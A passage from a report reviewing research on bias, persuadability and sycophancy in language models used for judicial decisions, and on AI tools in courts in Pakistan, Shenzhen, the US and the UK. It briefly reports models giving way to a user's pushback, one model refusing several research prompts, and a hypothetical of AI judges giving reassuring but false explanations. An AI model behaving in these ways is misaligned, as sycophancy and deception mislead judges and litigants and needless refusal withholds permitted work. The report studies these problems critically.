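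The researcher should also run each file twice without changing it, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 15 results differ between the identical runs, the interpreter cannot be responsible for all 40 changes.

### Sixteen models and 177,100 case files

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces JudiFair, the largest test of this type, built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total, and produced 177,100 versions of the facts. Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out crimes where an attribute could be legally relevant, such as bribery, where the defendant's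 occupation matters.

They gave these files to 16 models from several developers, most of them small or medium-sized, and used three measures. Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes when the attribute does. Bias is a change in a consistent direction. Imbalanced inaccuracy means the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. If courts gave both urban and rural defendants 24 months, and a model gave urban defendants 24 months and rural defendants 36, it would be accurate only for urban defendants.

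To measure bias, the researchers fitted an equation for each attribute:

ln(months in prison + 1) = *a* + *b* × (attribute changed) + (a term for each judgment) + error.

Each judgment has its own term, so the equation compares versions of the same case. A *b* of 0.05 means that changing the attribute makes a long sentence about 5% longer.

Testing many attributes will produce some false positives. The researchers ran 96 comparisons per model, and at the looser of their two thresholds, about 10 would look significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, 20 or more would look significant by chance only about once in 850 times. A model that reaches 20 is therefore probably biased, but the comparisons may not be fully independent because they all use the same model and the same pool of judgments.

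By this standard, 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis were biased, and 14 had imbalanced inaccuracy. Changing an attribute changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments on average. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age in only one. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and where household registration mattered, people registered in rural areas tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. Sexual orientation also affected some models' sentences. Chinese judgments seldom mention it, so the models probably learned that bias from other text.

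Newer models were not significantly less biased than older ones, and larger models were no better than smaller ones. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately showed more bias. One explanation is that real sentences contain human bias, so a model that learns to predict them learns the bias too. Another is that a model with more consistent answers may only appear more biased, because erratic answers make bias harder to detect. Models did show fewer statistically significant biases when the researchers raised their "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are.

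The study has weaknesses that matter if courts want to rely on its results. It counts the attributes that had a statistically significant effect on sentences, but this count does not show how many months each one adds. With about a thousand judgments per attribute, even a small effect can be significant. Some of the inconsistency could also be random. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and a court would be unwise to use a tool with errors that large even if it were perfectly fair. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, did not have significantly fewer fairness problems, but the researchers tested few models of that type.

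### Mothers and fathers in a Czech divorce

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested four models on a divorce under Czech law, which does not distinguish between mothers and fathers in decisions about who cares for the children. In each run, one parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent. The model had to divide the children's time between the parents, who were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other.

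Eve differs from Adam in more than sex. She also took parental leave and earns less, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. The same is true of Parent2, so the gap between the two neutral parents measures how much those facts matter without the names. Subtracting it from the gap between Adam and Eve leaves the effect of the names. The figures below are averages across the nine problems, in percentage points of parenting time.

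| Model | Extra time for Eve over Adam | Extra time for Parent2 over Parent1 | Effect of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Harašta and colleagues describe all four models as more generous to Eve, but this calculation shows no average effect of the names for Llama 3.3. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect varied greatly with the problem. A violent Adam got 27% of the time with the children and a violent Eve 68%, while the violent neutral parents got 29% and 30%. When a parent had moved the children to Prague, Adam got 29% and Eve 70%, but the neutral parents got 34% and 65%, so the names explain only about 10 points of the gap.

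The result for violence is so strange that it may be partly a recording error. If the model gave Eve about 30% and Adam about 70%, and the software sometimes recorded Adam's share as hers, the average would look much like the one reported. The full text of the answers would have made this easy to check, but the researchers did not keep it for most of them. They also ran no tests of statistical significance and call their results preliminary. The results for GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash are less dramatic and easier to believe, but a difference of 5 points could be due to chance.

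Czech judges may well have a similar leaning. They awarded sole custody to the mother in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. Mothers may more often have been the main carers before the divorce, so the disparity does not prove bias, but a model could still learn the pattern.

### Victims, doctors and famous companies

The tests on Chinese sentences and Czech parents did not measure how biased human judges would have been on the same files. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) made a rough comparison by adapting scenarios from published research on people. It tested for the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people rate somebody as more moral because something bad has happened to them, and the halo effect, in which one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influences unrelated judgments.

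Liu tested ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and averaged ten answers to each prompt.

| What changed | Effect on people | Smallest and largest effects among the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad (student's moral rating, out of 9) | +0.5 | +0.5 (DeepSeek V3.1) to +1.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| The employer sued for discrimination is prestigious (compensation) | 3 times as much | 1.6 times (ChatGPT 5 Thinking) to 3 times (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
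| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist (sentence) | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 13 months longer (DeepSeek V3.1) |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State instead of Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10) | +1.5 | +0.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to +0.6 (ChatGPT 5 Thinking) |

The models tended to favour victims more than people do, and to be less influenced by prestige. Unlike people in the original research, they did not judge a sexual assault victim less favourably for having consented to intimacy earlier in the evening. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several prompts.

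Ten answers are too few for some of these comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and a single award of $325 million adds $32.5 million to an average of ten awards. One run could therefore account for much of its apparent halo effect. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman in the assault scenario the maximum moral rating of 9 even when nothing happened to her, so its rating could not rise when she became a victim. Liu also changed the scenarios to prevent the models from repeating answers from their training data, so the models and the people judged slightly different cases.

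### Hiding the detail

If a model reacts to a party's race or sex, an obvious remedy is to remove that information from the file. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' decisions changed when such information was removed, though not in court cases. For GPT-4.1, the average change was 3.85 on a logarithmic scale of odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of a yes into 98%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it was 1.34, enough to turn 50% into 79%. These averages count changes in both directions, so they don't measure bias, but a separate test confirmed that both models favoured some groups over others.

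Hiding a person's ethnicity leaves other clues to it in the file, such as the way they speak, as postcodes do in risk scores. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which tested older models, GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of speakers of African American English and 35.3% of speakers of standard American English. A tribunal could easily delete a witness's ethnicity from a transcript, but rewriting the testimony in standard English would alter the evidence.

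### A lean towards the prosecution

A counterfactual test can only find differences between versions of a case. If a model convicts men and women alike too often, swapping the defendant's sex will not reveal the problem.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) found a bias in favour of prosecution in the legal analysis that AI produces for prosecutors. Companies already sell software that drafts charges and legal memos for prosecutors' offices, so such a bias could influence a case long before it reaches a judge.

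One possible cause of bias is the training data. Models that predict judgments usually learn from the statement of facts in finished judgments, and a court that has convicted somebody writes the facts in a way that supports the conviction. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) calls the result "guilty bias". Earlier researchers had tried to correct it by adding invented acquittals to the training data. The paper argues that a model trained this way can still err when given a one-sided account of a new case, because nothing in the account challenges the prosecution. In a benefits tribunal, the equivalent would be a model that relies on the agency's own summary of why it refused the payment.

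The paper proposes adding AI lawyers to contest the account. Courts use opposing lawyers for the same purpose, but this only works if the model can judge arguments on their merits rather than their presentation.

### How easily can a lawyer persuade a model?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether the quality of an advocate's arguments affects how language models decide cases. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of the same or other models acted as judges. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win half the time if the quality of its arguments makes no difference.

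They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. It runs from 0, when the advocates do equally well, to 0.5, when one always wins.

The advocates' skill affected decisions in every set-up. Averaged over all pairs, the better advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, the better advocate's win rate ranged from 63% with GPT-5 nano as judge to over 90% with DeepSeek 3.1.

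A low score is not necessarily good, since a judge who tossed a coin would score 0. GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, had the lowest average score, but it seems to have been guessing, since it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties. Among the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 16% to 18% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11%.

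Some of these changes would have occurred even with the parties in the same order, because the models' answers vary from run to run. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 92% of the time at its higher reasoning setting. Two runs with that level of consistency would disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so randomness could explain the 11% of decisions that Gemini changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time at the equivalent setting, so randomness would explain changes in at most 6% of its decisions. The order of the parties therefore appears to have decided some of Claude's cases.

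Suttle and Lillis also showed the models an argument for one side only. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed their answers, while the smaller models usually did. At its higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when a user replied to its earlier answer with the same argument. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of tests for Korean judicial work, checks for the same weakness by adding a hint to the instructions, such as that the lower court was right. A model may therefore agree with a tribunal member who argues with it, even if the member is wrong.

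Judges ought to respond to good arguments, so being persuadable is not in itself a bias. It becomes one if the better-funded party wins because of its advocate's skill instead of the merits. Human judges have the same problem, and the experiment does not show how often they would have changed sides after reading the same arguments.

### Why the results differ

A model that ignores sympathy may still be influenced by sex or ethnicity. In the war crimes appeal, the sympathetic details are easy to recognise as legally irrelevant, and GPT-4o explicitly dismissed them on that ground. But a party's sex may influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasons. Posner makes the general point that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

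A language model can be strict about rules and still be biased. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between the two people in each of 10,000 pairs of imaginary immigrants to the United States. GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the country without permission, and was much harsher on them than people were in the original experiment. Both models' choices also reflected stereotypes about nationality.

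The task matters as well. The road accident case had a legally correct answer, and a model that always finds that answer cannot show bias. A prison sentence or a division of parenting time can fall anywhere within a wide range, and small influences can move it. The good results come mostly from cases with a correct answer, and the bad ones from cases with a range of possible outcomes. If this difference explains the results, a model that applies a residence rule perfectly could still be biased when a tribunal asks it how disabled somebody is, or whether a refugee is telling the truth.

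The studies also measure bias against different baselines. Posner and Saran compared models with federal judges, and found that the models were less influenced by sympathy or more accurate about the law. Hu and colleagues, and Harašta and colleagues, compared each model with itself, so their studies can show that a model treats groups differently, but not that it does so more than a judge would. The bail judges in New York treated Black and white defendants of equal risk differently. A model with a smaller bias than theirs would be an improvement even if it failed a counterfactual test.

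Results may also vary by language and country, so a model that is biased on Chinese sentencing files may behave differently on English ones. Newer models may behave differently too. The most recent ones in these experiments are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released much more capable ones. GPT-5 already did well at avoiding errors of law, and more capable models should do better. It is less clear that they will be less biased, because in the Chinese study neither a later release date nor a larger size made a significant difference to bias.

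## What have AI assistants done in working courts and tribunals?

Judges in Pakistan, China and Britain now use language models on real cases, mostly to look up law, summarise papers and draft reasons. The courts that adopted these tools generally wanted to clear backlogs, so most published results are about speed. There is much less evidence on whether the tools have changed who wins.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

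The strongest study comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that they built with the country's judicial academy. They tested it with about half of Pakistan's trial judges (1,559 judges in 118 courts). For each question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the prompt, and cites them in footnotes so that the judge can check them.

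The researchers randomly assigned the judges, all volunteers, to three groups. Every group took a course of six lectures, but only the largest group learned how to use JudgeGPT.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

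Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts to find out whether JudgeGPT helped judges resolve more cases. Districts where more judges had taken the JudgeGPT course in early 2024 resolved more cases that year. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken it. The researchers estimate that a district with that share resolved an extra 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

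This estimate does not come from comparing the three groups, because the judges without JudgeGPT started their course in February 2025 and the court records end in 2024. A district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered, which was not random, although districts with high and low shares looked similar before the experiment.

The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised a whole district's output by 6.3%, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. Yet in August 2024 only about 40% of account holders logged in, and those who did sent about 25 prompts each that month. The number of cases closed by Pakistan's district courts also varies greatly for other reasons. It rose by 50% nationally between 2023 and 2024, after rising by more than 80% the year before. The analysis removes the national trend, but it cannot remove a local surge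 that coincided with a high share of trained judges.

The paper's summary statistics also give the share of trained judges in a district a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot be greater than 1. This may be a mistake only in the table, but if those values went into the analysis, a few districts could have produced much of the result. Still, the rise remained when the researchers left out one region at a time. It also appeared when they used the number of trained judges instead of the share, though with much more uncertainty. JudgeGPT may well have helped judges resolve more cases, but the 6.3% is a rough figure.

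Judges who work faster may make more mistakes, so the researchers also looked at appeals. At the median share of trained judges, appeals fell by less than 1% from an average of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, which could be due to chance. These appeals went to other judges in the same district courts. It may take several years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

The number of people logging in to JudgeGPT each month later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, or about 15% of those with accounts. Judges in Virginia also used risk scores less over time, but in Pakistan some may simply have moved to newer chatbots.

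### Neutral wording, unknown results

Mehmood and colleagues also tested whether JudgeGPT made judgments more biased. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score more than 4,000 judgments that participants had submitted during the courses. Each judgment received a score from 0 to 3 on two scales. One scale measured reasoning against women or in favour of conservative gender norms. The other measured appeals to Islamic legal or moral authority beyond what the case required. Judgments from judges with and without JudgeGPT had similar average scores on both.

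This result is less reassuring because the study could not have reliably detected a moderate change. The average gender bias score was 0.26 among judges without JudgeGPT. For judges who took the JudgeGPT course, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 lower to about 0.16 higher. Gender bias in their wording could therefore have fallen or risen by half without the study detecting it. The interval for religious bias is about as wide.

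The study also did not compare judges who used AI with judges who did not. In a follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots. Detection software classified about 15% of the text in their judgments as AI-generated. If chatbots in general made judgments more biased, they might have affected both groups, and the comparison would have missed part of the effect.

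A more basic problem is that the scores measure how judges wrote, not what they decided. Suppose a judge accepts 60 of every 100 claims by men but only 50 of every 100 equally strong claims by women, and often adds a remark about how wives should behave. If the judge starts using JudgeGPT to improve the drafts and the remarks disappear, the bias score falls, but women still lose ten more cases in every hundred than men do. The gap in results could even grow while the wording becomes more neutral.

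The paper's conclusion mentions bias in "case outcomes" as well as in language, but the measure it describes uses only the text. To find out whether JudgeGPT changed who wins, the researchers would need the results of many comparable cases involving men and women, or Muslims and members of other religions. Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court judgments, so the researchers relied on the ones judges handed in. Judges who could choose what to submit may have left out the judgments they were least proud of.

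More than half of the prompts in JudgeGPT's chat logs asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal term. But about a fifth asked JudgeGPT to do a substantive part of the judge's work, such as choosing the result or writing the reasons from the bare facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over whether a business had belonged to their late father, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. If the model favours one type of party, as many models did in counterfactual tests, these prompts are the most likely to bring its bias into a court decision.

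The course on JudgeGPT seems to have encouraged judges to decide the case themselves and then ask for help writing up the decision. That keeps the model's preferences out of the result, but it may also make it easier for judges to keep following their own preferences.

### Reasons after the decision in Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen, a city of 18 million people in southern China, have used a language model to help write judgments since 2024. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024), the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect judges to keep working in this order however much the technology improves, because judges remain accountable for the result.

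They also argue that this order may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. When judges have to write their own reasons, the writing can test the decision. Suppose a judge wants to rule against a tenant who was rude at the hearing. The judge has to explain why the landlord's unsigned receipt is reliable, and may find no good explanation. If the judge instead enters the result into a language model, it produces a fluent defence of the receipt within seconds. The judge's first impression then seems to have independent support, although the model defended the receipt only because the judge had already chosen the landlord.

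An earlier experiment on Chinese judges, reported in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, supports part of this argument. Some judges received information designed to make them dislike a defendant, and it influenced their decisions significantly less if they had to write down their reasons before deciding. A judge who decides first and then has a model write the reasons loses that protection. However, the experiment did not involve AI, and many judges may decide before they write even when they work alone. Liu and Li's own experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so it is not clear how often the model entrenches a judge's first impression.

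The system has since grown considerably. *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026), a news report on the courts' own white paper, says it had been used for more than 700,000 cases and 678,000 draft documents by the end of August 2026. The model still drafts a judgment only after the judge has settled the facts, the law and the result. It now also helps before the hearing by extracting key facts from the file, summarising the issues in dispute and outlining the hearing. During the trial it can analyse statements in real time, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

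As a result, the model's summary may partly shape the judge's first impression of the case. If the list of issues leaves out the tenant's best argument, the judge may go into the hearing without it in mind and decide for the landlord. The model will then write reasons for a decision that its summary helped to produce. Decision-first drafting protects against this only if the judge has formed a view from the original file.

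Shenzhen's courts report that each judge resolved an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). 吴 reports that the appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed decisions or sent them back fell by 65%. The white paper also credits better case management, more specialised courts and efforts to motivate staff. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

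Appeals and reversals can also fall without decisions becoming fairer. A well-written judgment may persuade the losing side that an appeal is hopeless, even if the result is wrong. Appeals from Shenzhen's district courts go to the city's intermediate court, which uses the same system. Judges at both levels may therefore work from similar summaries, and if both summaries omit the same argument, the higher court is less likely to correct the mistake.

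Neither 吴 nor Zheng reports separate results for different groups of people. These would be especially useful in Shenzhen, which has many rural migrants. In the large test on Chinese criminal judgments, several models gave longer sentences to people with rural household registration, though Shenzhen uses a different system and its judges choose the sentence themselves.

百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying out the Shenzhen system's functions through a national platform. Liu told 吴 that courts should bring AI under their own supervision instead of waiting to deal with the risks of judges using it on their own. The survey in Pakistan supports that view, since more than half of the judges without JudgeGPT were regularly using AI anyway. A court that runs its own system can at least keep records of what judges asked and what they changed, as Shenzhen's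 does.

### Error checks on American disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration, which decides claims for disability benefits, uses software called Insight to analyse the text of decisions drafted by its staff for possible errors. For example, staff might accept in a draft that a claimant cannot stand for long periods, but refuse her benefits because she could do a job that requires standing all day. Insight can flag the contradiction, and the adjudicator decides what to do about it.

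Like any tool that checks drafts, Insight might lead the adjudicator to reconsider the claim, or only to defend the refusal better, in this case by naming a job the claimant could do sitting down. Judging whether Insight makes decisions fairer would require knowing how often its warnings change the result, and for which claimants.

Published accounts of Insight deal mainly with the quality of drafts and the efficiency of staff. Both are worth measuring, because a clear error can delay a claimant's case by months while it goes back for another decision. But neither shows whether the software has narrowed differences between adjudicators or between groups of claimants. If staff can choose whether to use Insight, comparing users with non-users would not settle this either, because people who choose to check their drafts are probably more careful to begin with.

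Insight may also check refusals more thoroughly than grants. To refuse a claim, an adjudicator often has to identify work that the claimant could still do, which gives the software specific statements to compare. A decision to grant benefits may contain fewer such statements. If warnings therefore appear mostly on refusals, a busy adjudicator could avoid them by granting more claims, whether or not the claimants qualify. The warnings could also make refusals more accurate without changing their number. Only data on results could show which happens.

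Some English judges use a language model for a similar check. According to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described judges using AI to find inconsistencies in their draft judgments. They also use it to spot combinations of details that could identify somebody in an anonymised judgment. Judges can easily check either type of warning against the text, so these uses are safer than asking for a summary of papers they have not read.

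### Summaries in British asylum cases

In the UK, the Home Office makes the first decision on an asylum claim, and people it refuses can appeal to a tribunal. Language models now help with the paperwork at both stages.

The Home Office tested two tools with its caseworkers. One summarises the transcript of the asylum interview, and the other searches the department's policy notes on applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. In an evaluation published in 2025, the Home Office estimated that the first tool saved 23 minutes per case and the second 37 minutes.

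About 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed these from the pilot, so its estimate of the time saved presumably reflects the better summaries. In everyday use, somebody would have to find the faulty ones by checking every summary against its transcript, which would use up much of the time the tool saves.

The evaluation did not examine whether the tools worked equally well for different groups of applicants, because the pilot was too small. This is a serious gap because there are good reasons to expect differences. Applicants speak through interpreters of varying skill, and some describe traumatic events out of order or in fragments. If the summaries were faulty for 12% of applicants of one nationality and 6% of those of another, the Home Office would need about 350 summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting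 the difference. A trial large enough to measure the average time saved could still be too small to detect a difference of this size.

At the appeal stage, immigration judges use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that training materials encourage them to use it to outline the case, summarise the case documents, build a timeline and list the issues in dispute. They can transfer that list into a template for their decision. Lord Justice Dingemans, who heads the tribunals, told judges in a training video that this preparation would give them a firm grasp of the issues before the hearing. The tool is attractive because the tribunal has a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

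Judges are told not to use Copilot for analysis, and the courts service says that AI plays no part in weighing evidence or arguments. But it is hard to list the issues in a case without some analysis. For example, the Home Office might refuse a man asylum because it doubts that the police ever detained him and thinks he could live safely in another city. His lawyer answers both points, and adds in one paragraph of a long submission that he has since converted to Christianity and would face persecution for it. If Copilot lists only the two issues in the refusal letter, the template will have no heading for the conversion. The judge might still remember it, but would have to notice that something was missing from an official-looking list.

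Judges can also ask Copilot whether a draft decision deals fully with the evidence and submissions. This could catch the missing conversion, but only if Copilot checks the draft against the original papers. If it relies on its earlier summaries, it will miss any point they left out, and the judge will be more confident in an incomplete decision.

### Evans v HMRC

British judges rarely say whether AI helped with a particular decision. An exception is *Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 case in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal. According to Sargeant, it was the first reported decision in England and Wales in which a judge confirmed using Copilot. Copilot had been available to judges for about five months by then.

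Judge Christopher McNall used Copilot in a case where the claimants wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to disclose certain documents. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* (2025) reports that he used it mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He wrote that the judgment applied in the case had been "entirely mine".

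McNall explained the use of AI in a postscript, which Wade quotes at length in *AI use in the courts*. McNall thought this application was well suited to AI because it concerned only case management. He decided it without a hearing, and both sides had set out their full positions in writing. He heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

A typical asylum appeal lacks most of these conditions. The appellant usually gives evidence through an interpreter, and the result often depends on whether the judge believes that evidence. The immigration judges who use Copilot still assess the evidence themselves, but they may first read a summary that affects which parts of the story they ask about. McNall's reasons for using AI in *Evans* therefore support more caution in asylum cases.

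McNall chose to disclose this, and noted that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a decision. The lack of similar statements in other cases is therefore not evidence that other judges avoid AI. A party who loses because of a bad summary will also probably never know the summary existed.

### What a summary leaves out

A judge can check a summary's accuracy by comparing each sentence with the source. This will catch a wrong date or an invented quotation. But it will not catch an omission, even of the most important fact, because there is no sentence to compare.

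Omissions are hard to avoid because a detail's importance may emerge only later. An asylum applicant might mention in passing that her brother edited a newspaper, and a model summarising the interview could reasonably leave this out. If the Home Office argued months later that the police had no reason to take an interest in her family, her brother's job would be the best answer. A caseworker might remember it from the transcript, but would not know to look for it after reading only the summary.

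A summary can also create an apparent contradiction by omitting a qualification. Suppose an asylum applicant says in his interview that the police held him for "three weeks, maybe a month", and the summary records three weeks. At the hearing he says it was a month. A judge who relies on the summary will think he has changed his story, although he was consistent. Asylum decisions often depend on small inconsistencies, so omitting "maybe a month" could do more damage than omitting a paragraph about his journey.

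A summary can also make an applicant seem more credible than the transcript warrants, for example by blending two incompatible accounts of an arrest into one. Omissions can therefore help or hurt applicants, but they still create bias if they hurt one group more often.

Suppose 100 people who tell their story in English and 100 who use an interpreter all have claims that should succeed, and each claim depends on one detail. The summary omits that detail for 4 of the English speakers and 12 of the others, perhaps because interpreted answers are longer and less direct. Caseworkers notice half of the omissions in each group and refuse the claims where they miss one. They wrongly refuse 2 English speakers and 6 people who use an interpreter. The refusal rates differ by 4 percentage points, even though every sentence in the summaries is true and the caseworkers treat both groups alike.

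Nobody has measured whether anything like this happens in British asylum cases. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in the UK justice system and found public evaluations for only a small minority. None of the research she found examined the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. Evaluations mostly asked staff how much time they had saved and whether they liked the output, and neither question would uncover an omission staff had not noticed.

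The tribunal could partly remedy this by showing the summary to both sides before the hearing and inviting corrections, since the people who know a case best are the most likely to notice what the summary omits. However, a Home Office representative or an appellant's lawyer could do this much more easily than an appellant who has no lawyer and cannot read English. Unless the tribunal also provided translation and advice, the corrections would mostly help parties that already had representation.

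## Do people see an AI-assisted hearing as fair?

Appellants will rarely know whether an AI summary left out something important, but they will form a view of whether their hearing was fair. People who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the decision and the tribunal's authority. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research showing that a chance to put one's own case and an open explanation of the result both make a procedure seem fairer.

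However, a hearing can seem fair without being fair. People value the chance to speak even when it has little effect on the decision, so a tribunal could raise its fairness ratings by listening politely without changing its decisions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn that designers of AI judges might do this deliberately, by providing long hearings that never affect the outcome or reassuring but false explanations. Bias is also hard to detect from a single case. The man with the back injury knows how the tribunal treated him, but not whether it would have believed him if he had spoken without an interpreter. Surveys can therefore show whether people would accept AI in hearings, but not whether it makes decisions less biased.

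### Summaries in a British benefits tribunal

The experiments closest to real practice concern the UK tribunal that hears benefits appeals. Sargeant describes how Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) asked people across the UK to read about an appeal conducted with or without AI assistance, and then rate the procedure. The AI summarised the bundle of documents for the judge in one experiment (1,186 people), and recorded and summarised the hearing in the other (1,242 people).

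| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the bundle: process was fair | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Summary of the bundle: judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summary of the hearing: process was fair | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Summary of the hearing: judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

Ratings also fell significantly on every other measure, including dignity, privacy and transparency. Many respondents saw AI as a shortcut that judges should not take. Some feared that the government could use it to manipulate appeals, an understandable worry because the appellant's opponent is usually a government department.

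The groups in the two experiments that read about an appeal without AI should have given similar answers, but 57.9% of one group and 23.3% of the other thought the process was fair. The scenarios may have described different parts of the appeal, or one figure may include everyone who agreed and the other only those who agreed strongly. The drop within each experiment is therefore more informative than the difference between the experiments.

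People who read about an ordinary appeal may also have imagined a judge who studies every page. If so, the first experiment compared AI with an ideal judge, when the real alternative may be a tired one who skims. The experiment could have included another group who read that a human clerk had summarised the bundle. Their answers would help separate objections to AI from objections to a judge relying on any summary.

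Human checking might make AI summaries more acceptable. Sargeant describes a 2026 study by Meers and colleagues of note-taking in social care, in which people trusted AI notes about as much as notes written by a person if a human reviewed them, but less if nobody did. However, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) reports that no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK justice system has examined whether human oversight works. Promising human review could therefore restore trust even if the reviewers miss errors.

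### An AI law clerk in Kenya

Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, compared help from AI with help from a person. They surveyed 2,246 people, a sample representative of Kenya by age, gender and region. Each person read four short cases. In one, Martin sees a violent attack in a shopping mall and rides his motorcycle taxi inside to stop it, although a rule bans such vehicles from malls. The court uses legal research from either "a legal researcher" or a "special computer program" to decide whether he broke the rule.

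On average, people rated the decision's legitimacy 3.51 out of 5 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. The study was large enough to detect fairly small effects, such as the difference between decisions that followed a rule's purpose (3.59) and those that followed its wording (3.40).

The difference between the Kenyan and British results may have causes other than greater trust in AI among Kenyans. In Kenya the judge had help in both versions, while the British experiments compared AI help with no help. The Kenyan program also researched a point of law, which may seem less personal than summarising someone's evidence about their disability. The two Kenyan versions differed by only a few words, which did not include "AI", so some readers may have paid little attention to them. Kenya's courts also have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, which could make people more willing to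 accept any help for judges.

### People with reasons to distrust the system

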